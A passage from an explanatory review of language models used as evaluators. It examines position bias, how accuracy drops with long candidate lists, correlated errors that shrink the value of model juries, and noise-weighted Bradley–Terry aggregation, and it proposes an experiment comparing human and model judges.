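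Ties may inflate these bias scores. Norman and colleagues report a bias of 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B. Without ties, that score would require at least 11.4 percent of pairs to flip, but 7.7 percent did. A tie does not count as a win for the first slot, so a judge that declared ties in 20 percent of cases and split the rest evenly would score 0.10 without favouring either slot. The flip rate is therefore the safer measure, provided the evaluator also repeats the prompt unchanged to see how many verdicts change at random.

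The order of the answers matters more when they are hard to tell apart. Across 16 judges, the median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, a harder collection of pairs with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.127 to 0.380, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more stable. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so the results may not describe those models in normal use.

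A majority vote can also make a small bias look large, because it counts a slight but steady preference as a win. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won a majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions and a majority of GPT-4.1-mini's on 17. Norman and colleagues reported almost the same modest bias for the two models, 0.047 and 0.050, and 29 questions are too few to show that the models differ.

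### Long lists in one prompt

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the set directly, asking models to find one correct candidate among 5 to 160, and in some tests up to 640. The table covers two of their tasks, choosing the right passage for a question (HotpotQA) and the right diagnosis for a patient (MIMIC). We calculated the last column by estimating the correct candidate's strength from the accuracy with five candidates, then using the Plackett–Luce model to predict the accuracy with 160.

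| Model and task | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | Predicted for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% | 62% |
| Phi-4-mini, diagnoses | 85.0% | 9.0% | 12% |

With 640 diagnoses, GPT-5.4 was right 49.0 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent predicted by the same calculation. In four of the five rows, accuracy fell less than predicted from fixed strengths. As with RewardBench 2, however, the predictions are probably too low because some questions are harder than others. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that longer lists made the models worse judges.

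Lin and colleagues also found that the gap between the model's scores for the correct candidate and the strongest wrong one shrank as the list grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the strongest of 159 wrong candidates is likely to score higher than the strongest of four.

The researchers have better evidence on position bias. The correct candidates were spread evenly over the list, so a judge without position bias would make about 20 percent of its picks from the first fifth. With 160 diagnoses, Llama 3.1 8B made 81 percent of its picks there, Phi-4-mini 69 percent and Qwen3 30B 46 percent. Numbering the candidates backwards did not remove this preference for early positions. When the researchers moved only the correct candidate, Llama picked it less often in later positions, and the effect was larger in longer lists.

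Position bias thus gets worse as sets grow, at least in these small open-weight models. It differs from the better-known "lost in the middle" problem, in which models make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. The bias also did not follow the models' internal attention, a measure of how strongly they draw on each part of the prompt. Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later candidates but still chose early ones.

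Lin and colleagues added irrelevant text to short lists to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of candidates. Adding 7,520 tokens changed accuracy on passages by no more than 2.5 points for any of three models, but lowered accuracy on diagnoses by 3 to 8.5 points. Length therefore explains part of the decline on diagnoses and almost none of the decline on passages. However, the filler was a short paragraph repeated many times, which is easier to ignore than real candidates. Prompts with 160 diagnoses were also more than twice as long as the filler, at about 18,600 tokens.

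Llama 3.1 8B did about 20 points better with 160 candidates when the researchers combined its choices over several shuffled orders. Splitting the list into small groups and letting the winners advance helped about as much. Both methods call the model more times, so part of the gain may come from averaging.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for legal questions. Jev's choices were unstable for about 21 percent of questions with four options and 68 to 74 percent of those with 32. But the two groups contained different questions, and a model that guessed would also change its answer more often with 32 options, because it would rarely pick the same option twice.

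### Mistakes that repeat

Averaging judgments helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same model at a setting that makes its output more random. The correlation between errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

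By their formula, if a judge is right 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right 84 percent of the time. We calculate that the majority stays at 70 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.95, and reaches only 71 percent if the correlation is 0.68.

Yang and colleagues' own example is less suitable. Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3 percent with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. All three scores are below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so five votes would have lowered accuracy to 43 percent if the errors had been independent. Their better evidence is the formula's predictions, which missed the observed accuracy on this test by a median of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

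Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges (n) and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors (r), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as its best member, while independent judges would have reached about 94 percent.

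Kohli also provides one of the few comparisons with people on the same items. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to 3.9 to 5.5 for a panel of nine. People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing labels from the pooled answers of 100 people per item, so they can't capture a person who makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The same 100 people also determined which answer counted as correct.

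Models can be more accurate without making more varied mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer in 91 to 93 percent of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5, but their majority verdict was right far less often. The three stronger models are therefore the better choice for correct verdicts, but their agreement does not count as three separate confirmations.

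Splitting a large set into many pairs for a crowd to judge produces many partly independent judgments of each item. A single model asked the same question many times may repeat the same mistake. Its errors on different pairs could still differ, which is why comparing many pairs sometimes helps, but none of these studies measured how correlated those errors are for sets of different sizes.

### Inconsistent probabilities and LLM juries

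Some errors show up as contradictions between pairs. Suppose a language model gives A an 80 percent chance of beating B, and B an 80 percent chance of beating C. The odds are 4 to 1 each time, so under the Bradley–Terry model A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the language model gives 60 percent instead, no set of strengths can match all three figures, and the fitted strengths can only approximate them.

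In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight small open-weight models compare every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 articles in SummEval. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the models' preference probabilities, then again to the winners alone. Consistent probabilities would give the same ranking both times. For Qwen2.5 7B, the coherence ranking correlated better with human scores when it was based on winners alone (0.514) than on probabilities (0.448), because the sizes of the probabilities were misleading.

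When Qian and colleagues combined all eight models, the inconsistencies partly cancelled out, and probabilities did better than winners (0.494 against 0.473, averaged over four criteria). They then gave each judge k its own parameter σ:

P(A beats B, according to judge k) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_A − s_B) / σ_k))

Here s is an item's strength on a logarithmic scale, and σ is how noisy a judge is. If A's strength exceeds B's by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should give A an 88 percent chance, and a judge with a σ of 2 only 62 percent. The method estimates strengths and σ together, without human labels, and gives noisy judges less influence. Judges with fewer circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) tended to receive a lower σ. The correlation between 1/σ and freedom from such cycles was 0.90.

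This raised the correlation with human scores to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, had already reached 0.504, so the jury's advantage is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which judge is best. The method also requires access to the models' probabilities, and it can't detect a bias that most judges share. If most judges consistently prefer longer summaries, the method gives them more influence because they are consistent.

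The measure of circular preferences also seems to pick up position bias. Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for one criterion in a collection of chatbot replies. Each conversation had six replies, which make 20 groups of three. If each pair has one winner, at most eight of those groups can be circular, a rate of 0.40. A rate of 0.44 is possible only if some pairs had a different winner when the order of the replies was switched.

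Asking for a full ranking would remove circular preferences from the output, but the uncertainty that caused them could remain, and the evaluator would no longer see it.

### What researchers have tested with both kinds of judge

No study has tested these explanations by giving people and models the same sets of several different sizes. The caption study came closest, but it changed the question along with the number of captions and did not test a cause.

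| Explanation | Number of items varied for people | Number of items varied for models |
|---|---|---|
| Limited working memory | Not with texts | Not applicable |
| Reading time | Yes, two essays against ten | Not applicable |
| Fatigue | No, only the number of tasks | Not applicable |
| Ensemble perception | Yes, with circles | No |
| Position bias | No | Yes, from 5 to 160 candidates |
| Length of the prompt | Not applicable | Yes, with filler as a control |
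| Errors that repeat across calls or judges | No | No, only the number of votes |

The best-supported explanation for models is that position bias grows as lists get longer. For people, the extra reading time is well documented, but its link to memory is conjecture, as is the idea that readers can sense the average quality of a group of texts. The claim that these causes explain the different caption results is also conjecture, since no one has shown that the difference replicates.

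An experiment could separate several of these causes. People and models would judge the same texts in sets of two, four and ten, with the same question each time and every set presented in several orders. Letting only some people reread earlier texts would test the effect of memory. Adding unrelated text to some models' prompts, so that sets of two or four matched the length of sets of ten, would test the effect of prompt length.
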